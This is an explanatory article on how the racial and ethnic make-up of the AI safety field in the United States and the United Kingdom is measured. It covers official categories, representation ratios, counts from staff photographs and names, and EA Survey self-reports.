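# Racial and ethnic composition of the AI safety field in the United States and the United Kingdom

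## Who is counted, and how race and ethnicity are recorded

AI safety is research and policy work aimed at reducing serious harms from advanced artificial intelligence, such as those caused by systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend or that help people carry out attacks. Technical researchers test models for dangerous abilities, study the internal workings of neural networks, and design training methods and safeguards meant to keep models under human control. Governance researchers work on laws, standards and international agreements, and some advise governments directly. People in the field work at AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, nonprofits such as METR and Redwood Research, university groups, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

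The latest estimate, from September 2025, puts the field at about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. The figure was about 400 in 2022, so the field has probably grown further since September 2025. The estimate is worldwide and includes organisations in Beijing and Brussels, so the American and British total is smaller. It also depends heavily on which work counts as AI safety. It includes 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic and 15 at OpenAI, but no governance staff at Anthropic, and it omits academics who do safety work without the label. It does include 25 people at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, perhaps a quarter of whom work on risks from advanced AI. It also includes the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which focus on AI's present effects on society,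 work that many people would call AI ethics. If AI ethics or policy staff differ in ethnic make-up from machine-learning researchers, the field's measured composition depends on how many of each are counted.

No census records the race or ethnicity of people who work in AI safety. Researchers have to ask them, judge by their appearance, or use existing records, and the results of all three methods depend partly on the categories used.

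### The American categories

In the United States, all federal agencies use one list of racial and ethnic categories, which also applies to the civil rights reports that private employers file. The Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026) traces the list to 1977, when it had four races (American Indian or Alaskan Native, Asian or Pacific Islander, Black, and White) and a separate ethnic category for people of Hispanic origin. Agencies recorded a person of mixed descent under the category that best matched how the community saw that person. A 1997 revision separated Asians from Pacific Islanders and made asking people to identify themselves the preferred method. Since then, agencies have also been able to report one person under several races.

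The Office of Management and Budget's *Revisions to OMB's Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2024) merged the separate questions on race and ethnicity into one, "What is your race and/or ethnicity?", with the instruction to select all that apply. There are now seven categories: White, Black or African American, Asian, Hispanic or Latino, American Indian or Alaska Native, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander and, for the first time, Middle Eastern or North African. The separate questions had worked badly for Hispanic respondents. In the 2020 census, 43.5% of them either gave no race or were classified under "Some Other Race". The new Middle Eastern or North African category also matters for a field that recruits internationally. The 1997 standard classified Iranian, Israeli and Egyptian researchers as White and the 2024 standard does not, so the recorded share of White researchers on a team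 could fall without any change in staff.

Agencies have been slow to adopt the new list. A notice from the Office of Management and Budget (2026) gives them until 28 March 2027 to submit their plans, eighteen months later than the original date. DCI Consulting's *Deadline for Federal Agencies to Adopt Changes to Race Categories Extended* puts the deadline for full compliance at 28 September 2029. The Census Bureau had intended to use the new question in the 2027 American Community Survey, its large yearly household survey. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* (2026) reported that the bureau had dropped the plan in May 2026 and would keep the 1997 standard.

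In September, the Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) proposed restricting demographic questions on the ten-yearly census, including the one on race. The bureau could take the information from government records instead, according to Contreras (2026), in *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline*, but it has not explained how it would produce detailed racial counts that way. Public comment closed on 2 November 2026. For some years, American figures will use a mixture of the old and new lists.

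### The categories of England and Wales

British official statistics usually record ethnic group rather than race. The Office for National Statistics' *Ethnic group, England and Wales* (2022) defines this as the group that the person filling in the census feels they belong to, based on culture, family background, identity or physical appearance. Respondents to the 2021 census first chose one of five high-level groups, then an option within that group, from 19 options in total. The results were 81.7% White, 9.3% Asian, 4.0% Black, 2.9% Mixed and 2.1% Other.

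Several of the boundaries differ from the American ones. Arab comes under Other, and there is no Hispanic box. Some 76,000 people wrote in "Hispanic or Latin American" under "Any other ethnic group", but a Brazilian or Mexican researcher in London could just as reasonably tick White or Mixed. A Hispanic share for the British part of the field is therefore hard to find, and its absence from a British table is no evidence of how many Latin Americans work there. Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own lists, according to the UK government's guide to ethnic groups. Northern Ireland's has boxes for Chinese, Indian and Filipino people but no Asian heading grouping them.

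These lists change too. The census counted Chinese people under "Chinese or other" in 2001 and has counted them under Asian since 2011. Another redesign is in progress, and the Office for National Statistics (2025) received requests for more than 180 additional groups. The Government Analysis Function, the civil service's network of analysts, promises in its *Review of the ethnicity harmonised standard* to keep the five high-level groups comparable.

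### "Asian", nationality and migration

Both countries use the category "Asian", but it covers rather different populations. In the United States, 22% of Asians are Chinese American, 21% Indian American, 19% Filipino American, 9% Vietnamese American, 8% Korean American and 7% Japanese American, according to 2023 figures in NextShark's *The Asian American population is now 25 million strong*. In England and Wales, South Asians make up a much larger share. Calculated from the UK government's counts for the 2021 census, 34% of the Asian group are Indian, 29% Pakistani, 12% Bangladeshi and 8% Chinese. A laboratory in Berkeley and another in London could therefore report the same percentage of Asian researchers, most of them of Chinese or Indian descent, and the shared figure would not show that the London laboratory employed hardly anyone from the Pakistani and Bangladeshi groups, which together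 form two-fifths of the Asian population in England and Wales.

Neither list records nationality. The UK government's *Writing about ethnicity* notes that Indian, Chinese, Pakistani and Bangladeshi can each refer to a nationality or an ethnic group, and recommends "people from the Indian ethnic group" over "Indian people" where readers might confuse the two. A Chinese citizen on a student visa and a Californian whose great-grandparents came from Guangdong are both Asian in American statistics, though they reached the field by very different routes. Among Asian Americans, 54% are immigrants and the rest were born in the United States.

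Migration status is also separate from race and ethnicity. People born in Poland were the second-largest foreign-born group in England and Wales in 2021, at about 743,000, and the census records most of them as "White other". A British AI safety team of Germans, Poles and Australians could be entirely foreign and entirely white. A list of fellows' home countries is therefore evidence of how international a fellowship is, but poor evidence of its racial composition. The distinction also affects the comparison figures, because many US statistics leave temporary visa holders out of their racial categories.

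### Asking, looking, and the form of the question

The American standard ranks self-report first among the ways of finding out someone's race. Where that is impossible, an agency may ask someone who knows the person, match existing records, or have an observer make a judgement. Any count based on staff photographs, names or biographies relies on observer judgement. This method needs nobody's cooperation, so it can cover a whole staff page, but the observer cannot know what each person would have answered. Many Filipinos have Spanish surnames and many Black Americans have English ones, and a photograph is a poor guide to whether someone with one white and one Asian parent thinks of themselves as white, Asian or both.

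The Government Analysis Function notes that people may identify themselves differently at different times, for different purposes or depending on who asks. They may also give different, equally valid answers depending on the options offered. In the American tests before the 2024 revision, about half of a group of Afro-Latino interviewees selected only Hispanic or Latino on the combined question, although all had given both that and Black when recruited. When a form offered a Middle Eastern or North African box, 12.6% of Armenian respondents chose it and 79.0% chose White; without the box, 90.8% chose White. In surveys, people who skip the question may also differ from those who answer it.

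When a survey lets people choose more than one race, the results also depend on how the answers are added up. Suppose that out of 100 people, 70 tick only White, eight tick White and Asian, and 22 tick other boxes. The white share is 70% if it includes only people who ticked White alone, and 78% if it includes everyone who ticked White. The American standard permits both methods, and under the second the percentages for all groups add up to more than 100. On the single-choice form used in England and Wales, the same eight people would probably tick "White and Asian" under Mixed, and so would not count toward either the White or the Asian total. Differences in method can have a large effect. The share of Americans with two or more races rose from 2.9% in 2010 to 10.2% in 2020, and the Census Bureau attributes a substantial part of the increase to changes in question design, coding and processing.

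### The representation ratio

A share means little until one compares it with something. The usual tool is the representation ratio, a group's share of the field divided by its share of a comparison population:

representation ratio = share of the field ÷ share of the comparison population

A ratio of 1 means a group's share of the field equals its share of the comparison population, 0.5 means it is half that share, and 2 means it is double. The choice of comparison population often matters more than the arithmetic. The table below compares an invented field of 200 people with three invented populations. The field has 130 white people, 50 Asian, eight Hispanic, six Black and six from other groups. Each person is in only one category. Each cell gives the group's share of the comparison population, followed by the ratio.

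| Group | Share of the field | National population | Computer science graduates | Technology workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 65% | 60%; 1.08 | 52%; 1.25 | 58%; 1.12 |
| Asian | 25% | 6%; 4.17 | 20%; 1.25 | 25%; 1.00 |
| Hispanic | 4% | 19%; 0.21 | 13%; 0.31 | 8%; 0.50 |
| Black | 3% | 12%; 0.25 | 8%; 0.38 | 6%; 0.50 |
| People of colour | 35% | 40%; 0.88 | 48%; 0.73 | 42%; 0.83 |

People of colour, meaning everyone who does not identify as white only, are slightly underrepresented in the field, with a share 0.88 times their share of the national population. But this figure combines an Asian share more than four times the national one with Black and Hispanic shares that are a quarter or less of the national ones. The UK government stopped using the term BAME ("Black, Asian and minority ethnic") partly because it can mask disparities between the groups it covers. Official UK usage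 also counts white minorities, such as Irish and Polish people, as "ethnic minorities". On that definition, ethnic minorities make up 25.6% of the population of England and Wales, while people outside the White group make up 18.3%.

The right comparison population depends on the question. The national population shows whether people who work on AI safety resemble the public they hope to protect. Computer science graduates are closer to the pool from which employers can hire technical staff, and a comparison with technology workers shows whether the field differs from neighbouring employers. But both of these narrower populations already reflect whatever kept people out of computing earlier. In the example, the Black ratio doubles from 0.25 to 0.50 between the first comparison and the last, although the number of Black researchers stays the same. Computer science graduates are also a poor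 comparison for governance staff, many of whom studied law, politics or economics. The White British group was 74.4% of the population of England and Wales in 2021 but 36.8% of London's, so a London institute can match the national population and still differ greatly from the city's.

### What small numbers do

Most AI safety organisations are small, so a single hire or departure can change their percentages substantially. In a team of 30 with one Black employee, the Black share is 3.3%. It falls to zero if that person leaves and rises to 6.5% if the team hires another Black employee.

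Statisticians express this kind of uncertainty with an interval. The simplest textbook formula gives a range from −3.1% to 9.8% here, and a negative share of employees is nonsense. The Wilson interval avoids the problem. With *p* for the observed share, *n* for the size of the team and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

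For one person in 30, the interval is about 0.6% to 16.7%. The team's own share is known to be 3.3%. The interval applies to the wider process that produced the team, on the generous assumption that its members are like random draws from a larger pool. The team could easily have come from a pool that is 6% Black, like the invented technology workers, or 12% Black, like the invented national population. Even a team of 30 with no Black members has an upper limit of 11.4%.

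Larger counts narrow the interval. If 10 of 300 employees are Black, the share is again 3.3%, but the interval is now 1.8% to 6.0%. This excludes the 12% in the invented national population and just about reaches the 6% among technology workers. Getting to 300 people in this field requires combining data from many organisations, and the combined figure is only as reliable as the match between their categories.

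## Headcounts from staff pages, photographs and names

The most detailed headcount of AI safety organisations covers only part of the field and dates from 2020. In late February, its author went through the staff pages of 21 longtermist organisations and judged from the photographs who was white and who was a person of colour. Longtermists give great weight to humanity's long-run future, and many of them work on risks from advanced AI. Most of the organisations had ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good with the resources available and has supplied many of the AI safety field's recruits and much of its funding. *History of diversity efforts and trends in EA* (Wise, 2025) dates the count's publication to May 2020.

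### The 2020 count of longtermist organisations

The sample contained 459 people in 558 positions, because some people held posts at several organisations. About a quarter of the organisations focused explicitly on AI and were based in the San Francisco Bay Area. The sample included the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and the Future of Life Institute, as well as bodies that support the wider movement, such as the careers adviser 80,000 Hours. It also included 15 PhD students who were not employees but held scholarships through an AI fellowship run by Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety. The author left out DeepMind and OpenAI, two of the largest AI companies, because neither had a team page on its website.

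When a photograph left doubt, the author sometimes ran a quick web search. The author counted people who seemed multiracial as people of colour. The author also separated core staff from board members, interns, freelancers and research affiliates, and sorted positions by type.

| Group | People of colour |
|---|---|
| All 459 people | 14% |
| Core staff | 13% |
| Leadership roles, including board members | 4% |
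| Professional staff | 14% |
| Support staff, including interns and volunteers | 25% |
| Core staff at the 7 university-based organisations | 20% |
| Core staff at the 14 other organisations | 3% |

Ten of the 14 organisations outside universities had an entirely white core staff, and the other four had one person of colour each. The Open Philanthropy fellowship, which had diversity among its explicit goals, had nine people of colour among its 15 fellows. Those nine made up 26% of all the people of colour on core staff. Without the fellowship, the share of people of colour across all positions fell to 10%. At the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the share was 25%.

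Most of the people of colour were Asian, and Hispanic people made up 1.1% of the total. The author found only three Black people among the 459 (0.7%), one of whom was the actor Morgan Freeman, a member of the Future of Life Institute's scientific advisory board. The Wilson interval for the Black share runs from 0.2% to 1.9%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain why it is so low, even if the author missed one or two people.

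Some of the figures were out of date when they were published. 80,000 Hours replied that it would soon have two people of colour among 13 core staff, or 15%. The field has more than doubled since 2022, so most of today's jobs did not exist when the author looked at the staff pages.

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2020 count of staff pages. Wise's chronology, which runs to early 2025, lists later demographic figures from surveys and conferences but none from staff pages. Between 2017 and 2022, Wise also interviewed people connected with four organisations whose staff were especially homogeneous, and recalls that about three people of colour worked at the four combined. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* traces the careers of participants and alumni of nine fellowships, using more than 600 profiles collected by hand. Lawrence Wagner has urged people to look at the last ten fellowship cohorts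 and see who is missing. Profiles like these would make that possible, but judging race from them would raise the same problems as in the 2020 count.

### Mixed-race staff and the size of the error

In the comments on the count, a researcher on the EA Survey, in which people state their own race, objected that photographs would inevitably miss mixed-race people who look white. About 6.5% of the survey's respondents were mixed-race. The author replied that a handful of people who could well be white were counted as people of colour because they might be mixed-race. These cases made up about 1% of the sample.

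If 6.5% of a staff of 200 were mixed-race, that would be 13 people. A count that recorded only two of them (1%) as mixed-race and the other 11 as white would understate the share of people of colour by 5.5 percentage points. Correcting for this would raise a reported 14% (28 people) to 19.5% (39 people). That equals the share of survey respondents who did not identify as white only, so the apparent gap between longtermist staff and the wider movement would disappear. The author accepted that the two shares might be close.

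The true error was probably smaller. The two people in this calculation are only the doubtful cases. Anyone whose photograph clearly suggested mixed descent was already in the total. The calculation also assumes that staff were mixed-race as often as survey respondents were, which the author doubted. Since most people of colour in both groups were Asian, the author expected many mixed-race staff to be part white and part Asian, and about half of those to have Asian surnames. At the survey's rate, 459 people would include about 30 of mixed race, perhaps 15 of them with Asian surnames. Few people in the sample, if any, had an Asian surname and looked white, which is modest evidence that the organisations employed fewer mixed-race people than the survey's rate implies.

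The author also argued that the error mattered less in comparisons with universities, because mixed-race people were 33% of the survey's respondents of colour but 15% of the equivalent group at Stanford and 13% at Harvard. This argument is weaker, because the number of people misclassified depends on who is on the staff pages, not on the population they are compared with.

### Gebru's count at NeurIPS in 2016

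The best-known count by eye in AI was made at NeurIPS 2016 in Barcelona, a leading machine-learning conference. Timnit Gebru, then a Stanford graduate student and later a prominent critic of the AI industry, counted the Black attendees. The MacArthur Foundation's *Strengthening AI Diversity* reports six among 8,500 attendees. *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren't Racist?* (Metz, 2021) reports that Gebru remembered six besides herself, all men she knew, among more than 5,500. Black in AI, which Gebru later co-founded, reports six out of 5,500, including Gebru. These versions put the Black share of attendees between 0.07% and 0.13%.

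Gebru's count is best read as a minimum, because nobody can look at every face in a crowd of thousands. Even if she saw only one in ten of the Black people there, they would have made up little more than 1% of the attendees. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2019) reports a similar share from a survey around the same time, in which 1% of a non-random sample of AI researchers identified as Black, 26% as Asian and 60% as White. A count by eye can therefore show that a group is nearly absent, but it cannot distinguish 0.1% from 1%. It is also little help in measuring larger groups. Metz describes the audience at the opening lecture as mostly white men, with some East Asians and a few Indians, but that impression cannot be turned into percentages.

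Conference attendance also depends on money, visas and invitations. According to The Gradient's *The Far-Reaching Impact of Dr. Timnit Gebru*, Black attendance rose from six in 2016 to 500 in 2017, after Black in AI started. The number of Black AI researchers cannot have grown eightyfold in a year. In 2018, when the conference was in Canada, more than half of Black in AI's speakers could not get visas.

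Very few of the people Gebru saw in 2016 can have worked on AI safety. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, found that even in 2020 only 34 of the 6,946 papers accepted by NeurIPS and other leading conferences were about safety.

### How software infers ethnicity from names

To classify thousands of authors, researchers often use software that guesses race from names. The simplest version looks up each surname in a table. *Science under Threat?* (2026), a study of economists, used a US Census Bureau file that gives the racial breakdown of people with each of about 162,000 surnames, and assigned each author the most common group for their surname.

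Inferring race from surnames works well for some names and badly for others. Kozlowski, Murray and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches*, give examples from the census file. People named Rodriguez are 94.1% Hispanic and people named Washington are 91.6% Black, but people named Lee are 43.8% Asian, 37.3% White and 16.9% Black. A program that assigns each surname its most common group labels every Lee as Asian. It correctly labels about 162,000 Black Americans named Washington but mislabels about 117,000 named Lee.

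Some researchers set a threshold and count an author only if, say, 90% of people with that name belong to one group. Kozlowski and colleagues tested this on 1.6 million first authors based in the United States and found that thresholds undercount Black authors and overcount White ones, because few Black Americans have names as distinctive as Washington. They preferred to divide each author among the groups in the same proportions as Americans with that name. Ten authors named Lee would then add 4.4 to the Asian total, 3.7 to the White, 1.7 to the Black and 0.2 to the Hispanic. This gives better totals as long as authors named Lee resemble Americans named Lee in general. In machine learning they probably do not, because many of them may have come from China or Korea.

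A more elaborate method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), adds the place where a person lives:

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

The first term on the right is the surname's racial breakdown, and the second is the share of each racial group that lives in that place. The formula therefore gives someone named Lee a higher probability of being Black if they live in a mostly Black county. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026) compared BISG with language models that received a voter's full name and county. The test used 10,000 voters from Florida and 10,000 from North Carolina who had stated their race when registering, with equal numbers from four groups. The table shows the percentage of each group that BISG and the most accurate model, Gemini 3 Flash, each identified correctly.

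| Group | BISG, Florida | Gemini, Florida | BISG, North Carolina | Gemini, North Carolina |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 86.8% | 88.4% | 85.0% | 84.4% |
| Black | 48.8% | 81.7% | 53.1% | 80.0% |
| Hispanic | 88.8% | 92.3% | 77.0% | 84.9% |
| Asian | 48.5% | 72.8% | 60.5% | 84.5% |

BISG missed about half of the Black voters. Language models did better largely because they also used first names. Error rates can be even higher for other groups. *The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories in biomedical research* cites a study in which datasets that assigned race by various means, including algorithms, misclassified more than 80% of people who called themselves American Indian or Alaska Native.

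When a group is small, people wrongly counted as members matter as much as members who are missed. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 authors, 30 are Black. Software that finds 48.8% of them identifies about 15. If it also labels 2% of the other 970 as Black, it adds about 19 people, for a total of 34. That is close to the true number, but more than half of the people counted are not Black. If it mislabeled 5% of the others, the total would be about 63, twice the true number.

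AI safety researchers may be harder to classify by race than ordinary voters. Dasanaike cites evidence that BISG is most likely to misclassify people from racial minorities as White when they live in wealthy, educated neighbourhoods. Author lists also rarely include the home addresses that BISG uses alongside surnames.

### British names

There appears to be no equivalent error rate for Black Britons. The American methods depend on public data linking surnames to self-reported race, and Dasanaike notes that such data hardly exist outside the United States. British studies often infer a country of origin instead. In *Origin, gender and academic age diversity indicators for UK research communities*, Gök and Macmillan (2026) used NamSor, a commercial program, to do this for 535,456 researchers, and they state that the method does not recover self-identified ethnicity. A Black Londoner with Jamaican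 grandparents may well have an English surname, which would give the program no basis for distinguishing that person from a white Londoner.

NamSor's accuracy also varies with the origin of the name. *How well does NamSor perform in predicting the country of origin* found that the program recognised most Polish, Pakistani and Vietnamese names but did poorly on Tanzanian and Nepalese ones. In Britain, it would therefore probably identify researchers of Pakistani descent more reliably than those of East African descent.

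### Has anyone classified AI safety authors?

Researchers have applied name-based methods to AI and computer science in general. *Quantifying the Benefit of Artificial Intelligence for Scientific Research* (2023) used inferred race to study the careers of scientists who take up AI. *Predicting Star Scientists in the Field of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sorted AI authors into 13 groups, such as "Greater European, British" and "Greater African, Muslim". The groups include no category for Black Americans, and the method would probably classify many of them as British.

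No published study seems to have classified AI safety authors by race. Silva comes closest, but classified 2,182 safety papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 by topic rather than by their authors' race. Eight of the abstracts mentioned race, and none named Black communities.

Running the author names on those papers through the same software would give a poor estimate of the field's racial and ethnic composition in the United States and the United Kingdom. Authors at these conferences work all over the world, and only 21 of the 2,182 papers were mainly about policy and governance, so the count would leave out most of the people who do that work.

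### Objections to classifying people without asking

These methods raise ethical objections as well as doubts about accuracy. Gök and Macmillan published figures for whole research communities but withheld their guesses about individuals because they feared misrepresenting people, labelling them without their consent, and making more errors about some groups than others. Kozlowski and colleagues also consider inferred race suitable only for studying groups. *Comparison and benchmark of name-to-gender inference services*, a paper on the related problem of guessing gender from names, concludes that asking people is more accurate and avoids the offence of assigning them a category.

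Reporting only totals protects people's privacy less when the groups are small. Reporting that an organisation's core staff is entirely white classifies everyone on its staff page, and when a count records three Black people in a small professional community, readers can often work out who they are. The 2020 count includes an advance apology to anyone misclassified.

AI safety has roughly 1,100 full-time equivalents, most of whom work for organisations that could ask them their race or ethnicity. This makes the case for inferring it from names or photographs much weaker than in studies of half a million researchers, where the usual defence is that nobody can send a questionnaire to that many people, some of whom have left the profession or died.

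## Surveys in which people state their own race or ethnicity

Asking people their race avoids having to guess it from photographs or surnames. However, two surveys that reached many AI safety researchers did not report the racial make-up of their respondents. The closest large substitute is the EA Survey, which is open to anyone involved in effective altruism, but most of its respondents do not work on AI.

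### Surveys of safety researchers

In early 2024 AE Studio, a company that does its own AI safety research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. It advertised the survey on LessWrong and the EA Forum, two discussion sites popular in the field. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (2024) gives no results on race or ethnicity, but reports that men outnumbered women by almost nine to one, that most respondents were under 30, and that about 55% were politically progressive. AE Studio also published the anonymised answers, so researchers could calculate a racial breakdown from them if the survey asked about race.

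People disagreed about how well the sample represented the field. One reader, who had given up on the questionnaire because it was too long, expected the respondents to be mostly junior people on the edge of the field. AE Studio replied that about 80% had funding for their work and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year. Respondents included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, METR and Redwood Research. This is reasonable evidence that the survey reached working researchers, but not that the sample was representative of the field.

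Even a representative sample of 125 would give imprecise estimates for small groups. With three Black respondents (2.4%), the Wilson interval would run from 0.8% to 6.8%.

Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey was aimed at people doing, or interested in doing, work that the funder considered important for the long-run future. Rose (2021), in *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*, grouped respondents by the work they seemed likely to do, with separate groups for technical AI research, AI policy and other AI work such as forecasting. The profile shows that 39% had a doctorate or were studying for one, and 61% had attended one of the world's top 15 universities. It also covers respondents' work and involvement in effective altruism, but not their race. A racial breakdown would have described people the funder already knew about, many of whom worked outside AI safety.

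### The EA Survey in 2024

The EA Survey has asked about race since at least 2017, and the research organisation Rethink Priorities now runs it. In 2024, 1,866 of its 2,078 respondents answered the question on race. Of those, 75.0% were white (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 77.0%), 10.3% were Asian and 4.9% had two or more racial or ethnic identities.

That leaves 9.8%, or about 183 people, for everyone else, including Black and Hispanic respondents. Separate figures for these two groups are available for earlier years. In 2018, according to Rethink Priorities, 0.84% of respondents were Black and 2.84% were Hispanic. These groups are too small for much analysis. In one wave, the survey's researchers compared satisfaction with the movement across racial groups and found no significant differences, but the Black group had only 34 people.

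A full survey was due to follow in 2026.

### People who tick more than one box

In 2019, respondents could tick as many racial categories as they liked. White was ticked by 86.9% of respondents, and 6.4% ticked both White and another category. People of colour made up 13.1% of respondents if the group includes only those who did not tick White, and 19.5% if it also includes those who ticked White and another category.

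The 6.4% who ticked more than one category are hard to classify. The most common combination was White and Hispanic, and a person who ticks both might identify as white, as mixed or as a person of colour.

This affects the comparison with the 2020 count of staff pages, whose figure of 14% is well below 19.5% but slightly above 13.1%. An Argentine researcher with only European ancestors might tick both White and Hispanic on a form but look white in a staff photograph. The survey would include that researcher in its 19.5%, but the count of staff pages would leave them out of its 14%.

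Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* reports that around 83% of respondents selected White, and 75.9% selected only White.

### Has the white share fallen?

The 2024 results included a table of the white share of respondents in earlier years. For several years, its figures differ from those published before. The table below gives both sets of figures, and the number of respondents for the 2024 set.

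| Year | White share, earlier figure | White share, 2024 series | White respondents | All other respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 78.3% | 83.4% | 2,179 | 435 |
| 2019 | 80.5% | 80.5% | 1,691 | 409 |
| 2020 | 75.9% | 81.5% | 1,278 | 291 |
| 2022 | 76.3% | 78.0% | 2,464 | 694 |
| 2024 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 1,399 | 467 |

In the 2024 series, the white share fell by 8.4 percentage points in six years. Most of the fall came after 2020, and it is unlikely to be due to chance because the confidence intervals for 2020 and 2024 do not overlap. In the earlier figures, the share barely changed after 2020.

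Part of the difference comes from how people who did not answer were counted. In 2018, many respondents opted out of the question or preferred not to say, and the earlier percentages seem to include them in the total. Something similar may have happened in 2022. In *EA Survey 2022: Demographics*, Sleegers and Moss (2023) first gave percentages of all respondents in some charts, then switched to percentages of those who had answered. They also corrected a separate error in the charts on race. Neither change accounts for the 5.6-point gap in 2020, which the later table does not explain. The later series is the better guide because it treats every year alike, but the size of the fall since 2020 depends on that unexplained revision.

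The white share fell mainly because fewer white people responded. Their number dropped by 780 between 2018 and 2024, while the number of respondents outside the white group rose by only 32, from 435 to 467. Between 2022 and 2024 both groups shrank, the white group by 43% and the rest by 33%. The survey is therefore poor evidence that the movement has recruited many more people of colour, since the same figures could also result from white members losing interest in the survey faster than others.

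Some independent evidence also suggests that the change was real. In both 2022 and 2024, recent joiners were less likely to be white than people who had joined the movement earlier. That could mean that recruitment had become more diverse, or that people of colour tended to leave after a few years, which would make the older intakes whiter. Sleegers and Moss tested the second explanation by checking whether the white share of each year's intake rose from one survey to the next. They found no consistent rise, which makes changing recruitment the more likely explanation.

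### What missing answers can do

In 2024, 212 people took the survey but did not answer the question on race. Nobody knows what they would have said, but it is possible to calculate the most they could have changed the result. With *W* for the number of white respondents, *M* for the number of missing answers and *N* for everyone who took part, the white share of all participants must satisfy

*W*/*N* ≤ white share ≤ (*W* + *M*)/*N*

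The lower limit assumes that none of the missing people were white, and the upper limit assumes that all of them were. For 2024, the limits are 67.3% (1,399 ÷ 2,078) and 77.5% (1,611 ÷ 2,078). The following table gives the same calculation for the two previous surveys.

| Year | Took part | Answered on race | White, of those who answered | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2,166 | 1,569 | 81.5% | 59.0% | 86.6% |
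| 2022 | 3,567 | 3,158 | 78.0% | 69.1% | 80.5% |
| 2024 | 2,078 | 1,866 | 75.0% | 67.3% | 77.5% |

The lower limit is further from the published figure than the upper limit is. Most of those who answered were white, so counting all 212 missing people as people of colour changes the white share much more than counting them all as white. Neither extreme is realistic. If half of the missing people were white, the white share would be 72.4%. There is a clear white majority under any assumption about the missing answers, but the downward trend does not hold under every assumption, because the ranges for the three years overlap. The range for 2020, when more than a quarter of the answers were missing, is nearly 28 points wide.

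Missing answers can distort a small group's share proportionally more than a large group's. Suppose that 28 of the 1,866 people who answered in 2024 were Black, or 1.5%. If another 30 were among the 212 who did not answer, the true share would be 2.8%, almost twice as high. The same 30 people would hardly affect the white share.

These limits also cover only people who took the survey. Nobody has a list of everyone in effective altruism from which to draw a random sample, and the researchers suspect that less involved people are less likely to respond. The results also depend on how people hear about the survey. In an earlier wave, the share of respondents who did not identify as white only was between 17% and 28% for most referral channels. It was 36% among those who came through an email to organisers of local groups, because many of those groups are in countries where most people are not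 white. Advertising more heavily to organisers would therefore have reduced the share of respondents who identified as white only, even if the movement's membership were the same.

### The missing answers of 2017

The 2017 survey shows that a count of missing answers can be misleading. *EA Survey 2017 Series* reports that 1,069 people answered the question on race, of whom 88.9% identified as white, 7.0% as Asian, 3.3% as Hispanic and 0.7% as Black. It also reports that another 621 "preferred not to answer the question". Readers were alarmed, and some wondered whether people had refused in protest at being asked about race.

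One of the organisers explained that 554 of the 621 people who gave no answer on race had taken a shorter version of the survey, which asked about donations and left out race. The other 67 had skipped the question. It was near the bottom of the seventh page, and they seem to have given up before reaching it, since none of them answered any later questions. A further 120 people had ticked "Yes" for one race without ticking "No" for the others, which also made their answers look incomplete.

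Among the 1,136 people who were shown the question, the white share was between 84% and 90%. If all 621 people who gave no answer had been shown it, the share could have been anywhere from 56% to 93%.

However, the 554 were not a random group. McGeoch and Hurford explain in *EA Survey 2017 Series* that the short version was meant for people who had filled in the survey in previous years. The published figure of 88.9% white therefore leaves out many long-standing members. Later surveys suggest that these members were whiter than newcomers, so the movement as a whole may have been even whiter in 2017 than the figure indicates.

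The form had yes-or-no questions for White, Black, Asian and Hispanic, but no option for Middle Eastern or Native American people and no "Other". An Iranian respondent could answer "No" to all four or choose the nearest fit. Sleegers and Moss also found oddities in the 2017 data in several other analyses and called 2017 an outlier year. The fall in the white share looks steeper if the trend starts in 2017 rather than 2018.

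### The United States and the United Kingdom

All of these percentages cover respondents worldwide. Elsey and Moss report in *EA Survey 2024: Geography* that 34.4% of respondents (about 715 people) lived in the United States and 13.5% (about 281) in the United Kingdom. More than half lived elsewhere, including 32% in the rest of Europe.

White people were the overwhelming majority of respondents in most European countries. Asian respondents were more common in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Among the cities with the most respondents, London, New York, Seattle, Chicago and Toronto tended to be the most diverse. Elsey and Moss chart the breakdown by country but give no percentages in the text.

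The white share of respondents in the United States and the United Kingdom could differ considerably from the worldwide 75%. If respondents in the rest of Europe were 90% white and those in the rest of the world 50% white, the share in the two countries together would be about 76%. If those assumed shares were 95% and 60%, it would be about 68%.

A British figure would also be imprecise, because with 281 respondents, a white share of 75% would have a sampling margin of error of about five percentage points either way. About a third of respondents in Britain had come from another country, compared with an eighth of those in the United States, so the British part of the movement is more international, though not necessarily less white.

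Respondents could describe themselves in their own words, but the preset categories were mainly American and may not suit people elsewhere. Elsey and Moss also warn against comparing respondents directly with a country's general population. EA attracts people with more education and higher incomes than average, and how these relate to race varies by place. A gap between the movement and the public could reflect who goes to selective universities as well as what happens inside the movement.

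### Why the respondents are not the AI safety field

The survey's organisers invite anyone who identifies with effective altruism, "however loosely", to take it. In 2024, 28.7% of respondents said that their main approach to doing good was to work full-time on an important cause, and 8.6% worked on one part-time. These causes included global health and animal welfare as well as AI, so only a minority of respondents can have been working on AI safety. Many people in AI safety also have no connection with effective altruism, and so no reason to take the survey.

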